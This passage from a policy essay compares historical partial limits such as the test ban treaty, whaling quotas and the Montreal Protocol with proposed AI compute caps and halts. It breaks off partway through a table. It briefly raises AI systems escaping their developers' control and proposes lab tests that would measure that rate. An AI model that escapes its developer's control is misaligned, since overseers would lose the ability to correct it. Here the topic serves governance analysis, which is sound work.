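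The treaty therefore didn't displace a full ban that was ready to sign. If it hindered a full ban, it did so later, by removing many people's reason for demanding one.

### Tests before and after

The table uses yearly counts from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* up to 1996 and from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* after that. It leaves out the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

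| Period | Tests | Average per year | Underground | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1945 to 1963 | 600 | 32 | 141 | 459 |
| 1964 to 1996 | 1,446 | 44 | 1,377 | 69 |
| Since 1996 | 10 | fewer than 1 | 10 | 0 |

France and China, which never signed the treaty, carried out all 69 later above-ground tests. The countries that signed moved their tests underground. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped those countries develop weapons by making underground testing routine.

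But the averages make the treaty look worse than it was. Testing had been growing quickly, from 55 explosions in 1957 to 116 in 1958 and 178 in 1962. No year after the treaty had more than 79. Underground tests cost more, which may have held the number down. But both superpowers had just finished unusually large series of tests and might have slowed anyway.

According to NTI, the treaty prohibits underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. But the National Security Archive (2013) reports that gases and particles from American and Soviet underground tests sometimes crossed borders, and that both governments escaped public criticism over possible breaches. Countries that value a partial agreement may overlook violations to protect it, and it would be bad if they did the same under a halt.

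### What happened to the protests

Fallout had made nuclear testing a personal concern for Americans, as radioactive strontium turned up in wheat and milk. By late 1959, 77% wanted to continue the testing moratorium then in force. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how quickly this concern faded after the Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty in September 1963. Magazines published far fewer articles on nuclear weapons. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded after only 25 came in the spring of 1964. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965.

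That 48-point fall is much larger than the 8 to 19 points in the carbon-tax and pension experiments, but it measures something else. People could name only one most urgent problem, so war could drop in the ranking because civil rights had risen. The two polls were also about six years apart, and the Cuban missile crisis took place and was resolved peacefully between them.

Boyer gives several reasons for the change. Treaties made the danger seem smaller, and relations with the Soviet Union had improved. Underground tests were out of sight. Nuclear power gave people something hopeful to associate with the atom, and nuclear strategy became so technical that few outsiders could follow it. In Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, the historian Lawrence Wittner adds exhaustion and the Vietnam War to these reasons. The decline came later outside the United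 States. About 200,000 people joined anti-nuclear marches in 13 countries in the spring of 1962, and by 1964 the number had grown to half a million in 20 countries.

Still, in January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, listed the treaty among the events that had encouraged the public to turn to other things. Wittner agrees in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a nuclear weapons-free world* (2023), published by the international doctors' group IPPNW, that pressure to end testing declined once fallout was no longer a major worry.

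So the treaty probably did weaken demand for a full ban, though nobody can say by how much. It would have done so by ending the harm that people noticed while letting the arms race continue. An AI law that stopped deepfakes and fraud but let companies train ever larger models would closely resemble it. A compute cap would resemble it less, because it would restrain the activity that supporters of a halt want to stop.

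### Thirty-three years to the next ban

But Wittner also thinks the treaty showed that nuclear arms control was possible, and that it led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the later limits on missiles and warheads. Ploughshares' *Keeping Nuclear Testing Underground for 50 Years* likewise credits the treaty with establishing a framework for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

A series of commitments connects the 1963 partial test ban to the later comprehensive one. As the physicist Hugh DeWitt pointed out in the 1980s, the United States had promised in the 1963 treaty to negotiate a full ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 repeats that aim in its preamble. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, countries have since regarded a full ban as one of the nuclear powers' obligations under that treaty.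 In 1995, states without nuclear weapons bargained over whether to extend the treaty indefinitely, and its members agreed both to extend it and to set 1996 as the deadline for finishing a test ban.

But the promise of 1963 had little effect for a long time. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* describes the next step, a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. That was about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, so it left plenty of room for developing weapons. President Carter tried for a full ban from 1977 to 1980, but in 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it wouldn't resume the talks. In 1991 other countries tried to turn the 1963 treaty into a complete ban through its amendment procedure. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each had a veto, and the United States and Britain opposed the change. Progress came after the Cold War ended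 and most of the nuclear powers had stopped testing on their own.

Monitoring improved. Experts estimated in 1958 that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Burr and Montford report that tests above one kiloton are now detectable with high probability. The Joint Chiefs' conditions contributed to this, but Project Vela, the main American research programme on detection, began in 1959 because of the talks on a full ban. Continued testing also gave seismologists hundreds of known explosions to learn from. Because atmospheric tests were detectable from far away, the 1963 treaty needed no inspectors, so it gave countries no practice with inspection, the one task that had blocked the full ban.

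The 1996 test ban treaty failed to win unanimous support in the negotiations, so its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly and passed it by a vote, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026). It can't enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that 179 countries have ratified it, but nine of the 44 have not, including the United States and China. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

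Yet testing has nearly stopped. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, says in AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) that its network can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere. He told Elena Chernenko of the Russian newspaper Kommersant that more than 90% of the 337 planned stations and laboratories are ready, though nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. This is encouraging for supporters of building machinery before a halt, because countries already pay for and use a system to monitor a ban that doesn't yet legally bind them.

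The arrangement is also fragile. President Trump said in October 2025 that he had ordered new tests. None had taken place eleven months later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that a senior Russian diplomat repeated in November that Russia would respond in proportion if another country tested.

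### Whaling and poison gas

Two older limits also ended in broad bans after decades of failure.

The International Whaling Commission, which fifteen countries agreed to create in 1946, began with an annual Antarctic quota of 16,000 "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The quota covered all four species together, so crews had an incentive to kill the largest whales first, and quickly, before others filled it. The commission had no international observers until 1972, and Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 whales without reporting them. Antarctic blue whales fell from more than 200,000 before modern whaling to a few hundred.

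In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 for a moratorium on commercial whaling, to start a few years later. By then there were far fewer whales and whaling companies, environmental groups had built a large campaign, and many countries that didn't hunt whales had joined the commission. All seven countries that voted against the moratorium still hunted whales. The United States threatened to cut the fishing rights of countries that refused to comply.

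The quota system did help lead to the moratorium, which is legally a quota of zero that the commission could adopt by a three-quarters vote without a new treaty. An international body with the power to lower an AI compute cap could reach a halt in the same way. But the commission used its power only after most of the whaling industry had gone, whereas AI companies are growing quickly and have more to lose from a halt each year. The moratorium also has not ended all commercial whaling. Norway objected to it and resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same.

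The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Countries could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to use them in reply to an attack. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and the superpowers later stockpiled tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. Governments did not ban possession of chemical weapons until the 1993 convention. By then, Iraq had gassed Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens, and the end of the Cold War had made intrusive inspections acceptable.

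The 1925 Geneva Protocol covered both chemical and biological weapons, but governments banned possession of biological weapons in 1972, 21 years before they did the same for chemical weapons. Since the protocol applied to both, it can't explain the difference. Biological weapons were probably banned sooner because military planners doubted their value and the United States had already given them up. In exchange for an early ban, governments went without inspections that might have exposed the secret Soviet programme.

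### Pauses that biologists ended

In July 1974, leading biologists headed by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared the experiments could create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or caused cancer. Scientists seem to have complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as evidence grew that the experiments were safer than people had feared.

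The guidelines also helped prevent legislation. In 1977 Congress considered more than a dozen bills on this research and passed none, partly because scientists could argue that the existing rules were enough. Critics of partial AI measures fear the same argument. It did little harm in this case because the danger turned out to be small.

In October 2014 the US government began a second pause, stopping new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Privately funded work remained legal. In December 2017 the government resumed funding and set up a panel to review risky proposals one by one. The panel considered only a handful in its first years. In May 2025, after the argument over the origins of Covid-19, Trump ordered another suspension of funding for "dangerous" research of this kind, pending a stricter policy. A pause that has ended can still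 make the next one easier to imagine, although the pandemic probably contributed far more to this one.

| First measure | What it left legal | Years to a full ban | What drove the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Underground tests | 33, to a treaty not yet in force | End of the Cold War; bargaining over the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Whaling quotas, 1946 | Hunting up to the quota | 36, to the vote for a moratorium | Collapse of whale stocks; new members; American pressure |
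| Geneva Protocol, 1925: chemical weapons | Making and storing them | 68 | Iraq's attacks; end of the Cold War |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925: biological weapons | Making and storing them | 47 | Doubts about their military value; American renunciation |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Most other genetic research | No ban; guidelines in 1976 | Agreed precautions, then evidence of safety |
| US virus funding pause, 2014 | Work without federal money | No ban; review from 2017, new pause in 2025 | A new review panel, then the pandemic |

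In the first four rows, the full ban came when the main powers had less use for the activity, or after something terrible had happened. None of them shows a partial limit leading to a ban while the activity was still becoming more valuable to the countries that had to give it up. The ozone treaty, which supporters of gradual steps often cite, went from partial limits to a ban much faster.

### Barnett's two kinds of moratorium

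Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a short AI pause might become permanent. He divided moratoria into those that governments soon lift and those they later write into law as indefinite bans, but several of his examples do not fit neatly into either group.

Barnett counts the 1958 nuclear test moratorium among those that became permanent. But it collapsed in 1961, and the treaty that followed was narrower because it didn't cover underground tests, as the moratorium had. Governments replaced a failed halt with a partial limit, which is nearly the opposite of what Barnett's argument requires.

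His German example is better. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for three months. They never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. But Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and had weakened it only months before the accident. The moratorium revived a policy that many voters already wanted.

Bans on cloning people and on altering the genes of future children fit his second kind reasonably well. Many countries have written them into law. In the United States, Congress has blocked gene-edited pregnancies since 2015 through a budget clause that it has to renew each year, so a temporary rule has lasted without becoming permanent. Unlike with AI, few people stood to make money from either technology.

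Barnett lists a partial moratorium on genetic screening in 2013 among those that governments soon lifted. It was an order to one company, 23andMe, to stop selling health reports until regulators had approved them. The recombinant DNA and virus pauses also belong in this group, but both ended with rules in place. The AI equivalent would be a pause that ends in licensing, which people who want a halt would consider a defeat.

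Barnett expects an AI pause to last because nobody could prove that a new system was safe. The biologists at Asilomar couldn't prove their experiments were safe either, but they agreed on precautions and went back to work because they badly wanted to and no one with the power to stop them objected strongly enough. AI companies would want to resume at least as much as the biologists did.

### The trouble with famous cases

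These cases are a biased sample, because people remember limits that came before a ban or failed dramatically, and forget the rest. Suppose governments put partial limits on 50 dangerous activities and eventually banned 10 of them, but also banned 10 of 50 similar activities that they had never limited. Without the second group for comparison, a historian could tell ten true stories in which a ban followed a partial limit and not see that the limits had made no difference.

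A 1980 UN convention restricted landmines under one protocol and incendiary weapons, such as napalm, under another. In 1997 more than 120 countries signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Incendiary weapons still have no such ban, so looking only at landmines would make the convention seem more of a step toward bans than it was.

Restraint can also look rarer than it is because people forget examples of it. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has collected dozens of examples of technologies that governments or companies delayed or abandoned. States started or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas argues that such cases are easy to miss because there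 is no weapon to remember, and that people often assume afterwards that the technology would never have worked.

His list is good evidence against the claim that countries always build whatever gives them power. It is less useful for judging whether small limits lead to large ones, because many of the cases involved no earlier limit. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological weapons after an attempt to ban them by treaty failed. Cost, rivalry between departments or error held back other technologies. For centuries, hardly anyone in England invested in mechanised sawmills because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

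Maas doesn't claim that restraint on AI would be easy, or that it is yet the right policy. He thinks past restraint was easier where a technology took long and uncertain effort with nothing to sell in the meantime, where one institution controlled the work, or where the public disliked the idea. AI development has many owners and earns money at every stage. Public dislike may be the condition that has changed most since he wrote, if the 2026 polls are a guide.

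A fairer test would be to list every international agreement between 1899 and 1990 that restricted a weapon or technology without banning it, and record what happened over the next 40 years. For each agreement, researchers would look for a similar activity that governments had not restricted. They would also need to record how much each activity was worth to the leading countries when the first limit began, since governments may choose to limit activities they are already willing to give up.

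## How the Montreal Protocol moved from cuts to a phaseout, and whether AI limits could

In September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam. Less than three years later, they agreed to stop using them altogether. This is the best precedent for people who expect partial AI limits to lead to a halt, because CFCs were still a large and profitable business when governments decided to ban them.

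### From research to a ban

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to study the problem but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring.

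The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. The table gives its limits for developed countries. The baseline for CFCs is each country's 1986 level, and the baseline for the last row is based mainly on the average for 2011 to 2013. The first schedule is from the original text, as printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

| Date | Meeting | What governments decided |
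|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Vienna | Research and cooperation; no limits |
| September 1987 | Montreal | Freeze CFCs from mid-1989, cut them by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998 |
| June 1990 | London | End CFCs by 2000 |
| November 1992 | Copenhagen | Cut CFCs by 75% from 1994 and end them from 1996 |
| October 2016 | Kigali | Cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a replacement for CFCs, by 85% by 2036 |

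Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-destroying substances that the Montreal Protocol bans, according to *Climate action whose time is here* in The New Indian Express. Ozone should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040. The article reports that Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN's environment programme during the negotiations, called the treaty a "start and strengthen" agreement. Governments began with limited cuts, and experience gave them the confidence to go further.

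Governments didn't turn every limit in the treaty into a ban. HFCs don't damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate, so governments added them to it in Kigali. The schedule for cutting HFCs stops at 15% of the starting level in developed countries and 15% or 20% in developing ones.

### How the treaty makes its own limits stricter

The Montreal Protocol contains a ratchet, a built-in procedure that makes limits stricter over time and hard to loosen. It has four steps:

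1. **Assessment.** At least every four years, governments review the limits using scientific, environmental, technical and economic evidence. They appoint expert panels at least a year before each review (Article 6).
2. **Proposal.** The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed change to all members at least six months before they vote on it.
3. **Decision.** Members try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change. Under the original rule, the majority also had to account for at least half of the members' consumption. Today it must include a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones.
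4. **Effect.** The change, called an adjustment, normally binds every member six months after the members receive official notice of it. Nobody has to ratify it, and it binds even those who voted against it (Article 2, paragraph 9).

The original text also made it easier to tighten the limits than to loosen them. The 50% cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the members voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A deeper cut also needed two-thirds of the members voting, but they had to represent only half of consumption. A group with 40% of consumption could therefore block the cancellation of the 50% cut, but it could block a deeper cut only if it also had more than a third of the votes.

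Adjustments can change the limits only on chemicals that the treaty already covers. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, as the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* explains. Governments used both procedures in London. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, about eight months after the meeting. The London amendment did not take effect until August 1992.

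An adjustment can be very short. The Montreal Protocol's 1995 *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* tightened the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a temporary substitute for CFCs, by replacing the words "three point one" with "two point eight".

Trade rules gave countries a reason to join (Article 4). Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop selling to them. They also planned to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Under the current text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a country that rejects the limits on a chemical counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical, so refusing to ratify an amendment can restrict its trade with members.

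Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person could follow the schedule ten years late (Article 5). In 1987 richer countries promised only to make aid easier to obtain, and China and India stayed out. In London, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the extra costs that developing countries face in giving up the chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

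### Why governments went beyond the first cuts

The economist Scott Barrett stresses the trade rules in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Suppose a country gains 4 by staying outside the treaty and selling cheap CFCs, but loses 1 for every tenth of world trade that members control. The country does better by joining only once members control more than 40% of world trade, and each country that joins increases the loss from staying out for the rest. The treaty couldn't take effect until at least eleven countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the trade rules would apply only once the membership was large.

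Barrett's account explains well why almost every country joined, but not as well why the target moved from 50% to zero, since the trade rules were in the treaty from the start. The rules may have made deeper cuts less frightening, because a company couldn't easily avoid the cuts by moving its factory to a non-member and exporting from there.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gives more credit to diplomacy and new science in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). When governments signed the protocol, scientists hadn't yet established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Research flights over Antarctica in August and September 1987 found strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible. In March 1988 an international panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere.

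Infobae's *De Estocolmo a Ginebra* (2026) attributes the treaty to a rare combination of solid scientific consensus, visible damage and available substitutes, which fits 1990 better than 1987. Governments were still unsure about all three when they agreed to the first cuts, which is encouraging for people who want AI limits before the evidence is complete.

Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), emphasises the expert panels that assessed substitutes. Many of their members were engineers from companies that made or used CFCs, so they knew which cuts were practical. Each new limit gave companies a reason to look for substitutes. The panels reported what the companies found, and governments could then agree to a stricter limit. Parson's explanation fits the timing best because panels reported in 1989 and 1991, shortly before the decisions in London and Copenhagen.

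Another explanation is that the producers stood to gain. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a ban on cheap CFCs would create a market for its more expensive substitutes. But DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and expanded it in 1986. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. Twenty days later, after the scientists' report on the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

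The hope of selling substitutes therefore helps explain why DuPont, the largest producer, didn't fight the phaseout, but not why governments began to limit CFCs. Even DuPont couldn't expect to keep all its market. Electronics companies, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to make them in ways that required no cleaning.

The most useful part of this history for AI is that limits, or the expectation of them, brought substitutes for CFCs to market. But chemists already knew which compounds might work, and companies mainly had to test them and build factories.

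### Why the Kyoto Protocol didn't tighten in the same way

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 also began with modest cuts. Developed countries were to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The protocol's supporters expected later rounds to be stricter and to include more countries.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter limits | An adjustment binds all members without ratification | An amendment needed ratification, and each country had to consent in writing to its own target |
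| Countries that stay out | Lose trade in the controlled chemicals | Face no trade penalty |
| Developing countries | Later limits, with their extra costs paid | No limits |
| United States | Ratified in 1988 | Never ratified |

In 2012, governments did agree to a second round of cuts. By then Canada had withdrawn, and Japan and Russia took on no new targets. The amendment containing the cuts took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

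A better procedure might not have saved Kyoto. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country took part. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer later estimated that Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. Many economists now consider such estimates of climate damage too low, but the treaty looked like a bad bargain when American politicians were deciding on it. An adjustment clause lets governments quickly make cuts that most of them already want, but it can't make a government want a cut that it expects to lose from.

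The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced targets negotiated between governments with pledges that each country sets and revises. Countries are supposed to make each pledge more ambitious than the last, but a country that doesn't faces no penalty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that new pledges were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 members had submitted one by September.

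### Chips are easier to control than CFCs

In a forum post, Baxter proposes an AI treaty modelled on Montreal that would cap the size of training runs. Baxter argues that advanced chips, unlike the models themselves, are physical, expensive and made in only a few places. In this respect AI is easier to limit than CFCs were, because dozens of countries could have built a CFC factory, but hardly any can make advanced chips without imported machines.

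Trade rules could therefore be harsher than Montreal's. The draft by Scher and colleagues would deny non-members the AI chips and chip factories that could let them develop superintelligence without supervision. A country that imports all its chips would have to give up most large-scale AI if it stayed out. The threat would be weaker against China, which makes some of its own chips, and would have no force against the United States, whose companies design most of the best ones. In Barrett's terms, trade rules could bring in the rest of the world once China and the United States had joined, but something else would have to persuade those two.

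A ten-year delay for developing countries, like Montreal's, would be dangerous in an AI treaty because companies could train their models wherever the limits took effect last. China, now second in AI, qualified for the delay under Montreal. Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding reluctant countries in other ways, such as with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These rewards could serve the same purpose as Montreal's Multilateral Fund without delaying the limits for any country.

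National measures could also contribute to an international agreement on AI, as they did for ozone. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an international institution to develop advanced AI, cites the CFC phaseout as a precedent, and suggests that national moratoria could together become the basis for a treaty. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and the protocol's preamble mentions such national precautions. But that ban gave other countries almost no competitive advantage, whereas a country that unilaterally stopped training frontier models would give its rivals a chance to catch up.

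### What would replace frontier models

Refrigerator buyers wanted cold food and didn't care which gas kept it cold. Many AI customers might similarly be content with existing models or specialised tools. But the companies selling frontier models compete by offering something better than last year's model, and investors value them for what future models might do. No available substitute would give these companies the same profits.

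A halt would save AI companies the cost of training, and those with approved models might enjoy a monopoly. Companies could find this attractive if investors came to doubt that larger models would pay for themselves. But it is a weak basis for a treaty, because each company would still prefer to continue while its rivals stopped.

Chip makers are closer to DuPont's position. If governments phased out chips that can train models, as in the proposed "hardwired" pause, a manufacturer with an inference-only chip ready to sell could profit from the ban. Like DuPont, it would probably need to expect the ban before it spent much on the substitute.

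Substitutes can also bring their own dangers. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* describes the move from CFCs to HFCs as a shift to safer technology, but governments spent years negotiating limits on HFCs too. A treaty that steered companies away from large training runs and toward other ways of improving AI would need the power to restrict those methods later. Under Montreal's rules, adding them would require an amendment, with the delays that involves.

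### Harm that nobody can measure in the air

Air samples can reveal illegal CFC production. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although every member of the Protocol should have stopped producing it by 2010. Air samples from South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Neighbouring countries could not detect a secret AI training run this way, because it leaves no such trace in the air.

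Besides measuring cheating, scientists could track how much ozone was left and how much chlorine was destroying it, so they could estimate what a 50% cut would achieve and how much more a phaseout would. Nobody can yet make such a calculation for AI. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, contrasts two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour: Yoshua Bengio, who considers AI a possible threat to humanity's existence, and Yann LeCun, who has called such claims "complete B.S."

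The UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which could become the counterpart of Montreal's assessment panels. According to Infobae, the panel warned in June 2026 that catastrophic harm was possible, but a negotiator could not use that warning to decide whether to set a cap at 10²⁶ or 10²⁴ FLOP.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) names three conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed: clear scientific consensus on the risks, identifiable alternatives, and money for the countries that needed help. It adds that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and affects competition more directly. Of the three conditions, only funding currently looks easy to meet.

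### What a cheater could gain

An illegal CFC producer could profit from selling a cheap gas. The damage to the ozone layer was slow, so other members had years to find the factory. A country that secretly built superintelligence might gain a permanent military and economic advantage. It might also lose control of the system, in which case everyone would suffer, including that country.

Suppose a leader values winning such a race at 100, a catastrophe at −1,000, and keeping to the agreement at 0. If the leader thinks superintelligence has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and is otherwise sure of winning, cheating has an expected value of 95 − 50 = 45. If the leader puts the chance at 15%, the value is 85 − 150 = −65. Cheating has the higher expected value when the leader's estimate is below about 9%, and complying does when it is above that, even if nobody would ever discover the cheating.

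The numbers are invented, and a real leader would also worry that the other side was cheating. But the temptation depends on what leaders believe about the danger. Countries in the Montreal Protocol faced no comparable temptation, because none of them could dominate the world by making refrigerant.

### Whether AI could start with a Vienna Convention

Some governments are proposing a first step like the one taken in 1985. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that Singapore suggested a framework convention on AI at the UN in September 2026, and Türkiye a UN convention. The newsletter argues for international aviation as a model instead, because AI, like flying, is already part of daily life and needs rules that can change with the technology. The United States is an obstacle to either approach. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* notes that Michael Kratsios,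 President Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised international control at the Security Council. Neither the United States nor China signed the September declaration on keeping AI under human control.

Lennart Finke accepts the Vienna Convention's two-stage method but reverses the order. Ozone loss was slow enough for governments to do research before they set limits. Because AI develops so much faster, he would have governments limit compute at once and decide later when to relax the limit. A new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit within five years. If members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

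Finke's plan addresses speed but lacks Montreal's ratchet. A country that wanted the limit to end could delay, object to every proposed condition, and then refuse to extend it. Under the original Montreal text, a country that refused to agree was still bound by the 50% cut.

The notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advise governments not to begin with smaller steps that leave AI research running. The drafters think the situation is already out of hand, and they aren't confident that it will become clearer before it is too late. On their view, governments can't count on having years to strengthen an AI treaty, as they did with the ozone treaty. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's proposal, Aaron Scher still calls Montreal an interesting precedent. He uses such treaties to show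 that governments have done similar things before, but he warns his audience not to conclude that an AI treaty would be normal or sure to work.

### An adjustment clause for a compute cap

A fixed compute cap permits more capable models every year, because algorithms improve. Montreal's procedure for changing limits would be too slow to keep up. A proposal has to circulate for six months before the vote, and the result normally takes another six months to become binding. If algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, the cap would be three times too loose by the time the change took effect. If governments had also waited four years after the last review to propose the change, the cap could be 243 times too loose.

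The draft by Scher and colleagues allows much faster changes. The head of the treaty's technical body could alter the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Because the council starts with the United States and China and decides by consensus, either country could end an emergency reduction by withholding its approval.

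A clause could combine this speed with Montreal's original rule that a cut happens unless members stop it:

1. No member permits a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. Every six months, a scientific panel estimates how much computation now produces the capability that 10²⁶ FLOP produced when this agreement took effect.
3. The limit falls to that amount after 30 days, unless two-thirds of the members, including both the United States and China, vote to stop it.
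4. If the panel reports new evidence of danger, two-thirds of the members, including the United States and China, may lower the limit further. The new limit binds all members after 30 days, without ratification.
5. Members may raise the limit only by consensus, and only after the panel reports that developers have met the agreed safety conditions.
6. No member supplies AI chips, or machines for making them, to a state that has not accepted the current limit.

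If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit would fall to about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP after six months and 3.3 × 10²⁵ after a year. After four and a half years it would be below the 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft. The third paragraph would hold the capability of newly trained models roughly constant without anyone having to agree on how dangerous AI is. If that paragraph applied worldwide and inspectors could enforce it, the limit would be close to a halt.

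Companies would therefore fight over the panel's estimate. If the panel reported that efficiency was doubling each year when it was really tripling, the limit after three years would be about 3.4 times too high. The panel would need access to the companies' research to avoid such errors, and companies that wanted a higher limit would have reason to hide their best methods.

The voting rule in the clause above is a compromise with powerful countries. It takes both leading countries to stop an automatic reduction, but either can veto a further one. If votes depended on computing capacity, as they once partly depended on CFC consumption, the United States could probably block any reduction by itself. Governments have adopted adjustments to the Montreal Protocol by consensus, so nobody knows whether a great power would obey one it had voted against.

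Each country would also need a domestic law that tightens when the treaty does. In 1990 the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the American phaseout whenever the Montreal schedule became stricter. Without a similar law for AI, Congress could fight over each reduction in the cap, and a two-thirds vote by the treaty's members to lower it would have little effect on American data centres.

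### The missing condition that matters most

The lack of a profitable substitute is a serious obstacle, but the history of CFCs suggests that companies develop substitutes once they expect limits. Cheating is more dangerous with AI than with CFCs, but the danger depends partly on how many leaders believe that winning the race could kill them too. Agreement about the harm matters most, because it affects both the willingness to set limits and the temptation to break them.

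Climate change is a counterexample. Perlo writes that scientists had reached an extremely strong consensus on its human causes by 2001, yet global emissions kept rising. But a country that burns more coal keeps the benefit and bears only a small part of the damage, while a country that built a superintelligence it couldn't control would bear the full damage. If its leaders believed this, their position would be closer to that of American leaders on CFCs, who faced estimated harm to their own country that far exceeded the cost of acting.

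The ozone scientists' report of March 1988 persuaded DuPont within days because it contained measurements that the company couldn't dismiss. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be tests that American and Chinese laboratories ran separately on their own models, using the same methods. The tests could measure, for example, how often a model tries to escape its developer's control and how that changes as models become more capable. If both countries found the rate rising despite their best safety work, a panel could present that evidence to governments when they next voted on the cap.

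## Which design features matter, and whether there is time for steps

A compute cap that tightens every six months and a licensing law that every large company can satisfy are both partial measures, but one could make a halt more likely and the other less likely. Some people therefore judge each measure by its design. The AI Futures Project comes close to this view. It supports several ways of slowing American companies, but warns that a poor version of one of them, licensing by assessed risk, could crowd out approaches that are harder to game.

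### How much demand a measure can afford to lose

The chance of a halt is the chance that demand for one becomes strong enough, multiplied by the chance that the machinery to carry it out is ready when that happens. All the numbers here are invented.

| Case | Demand | Readiness | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
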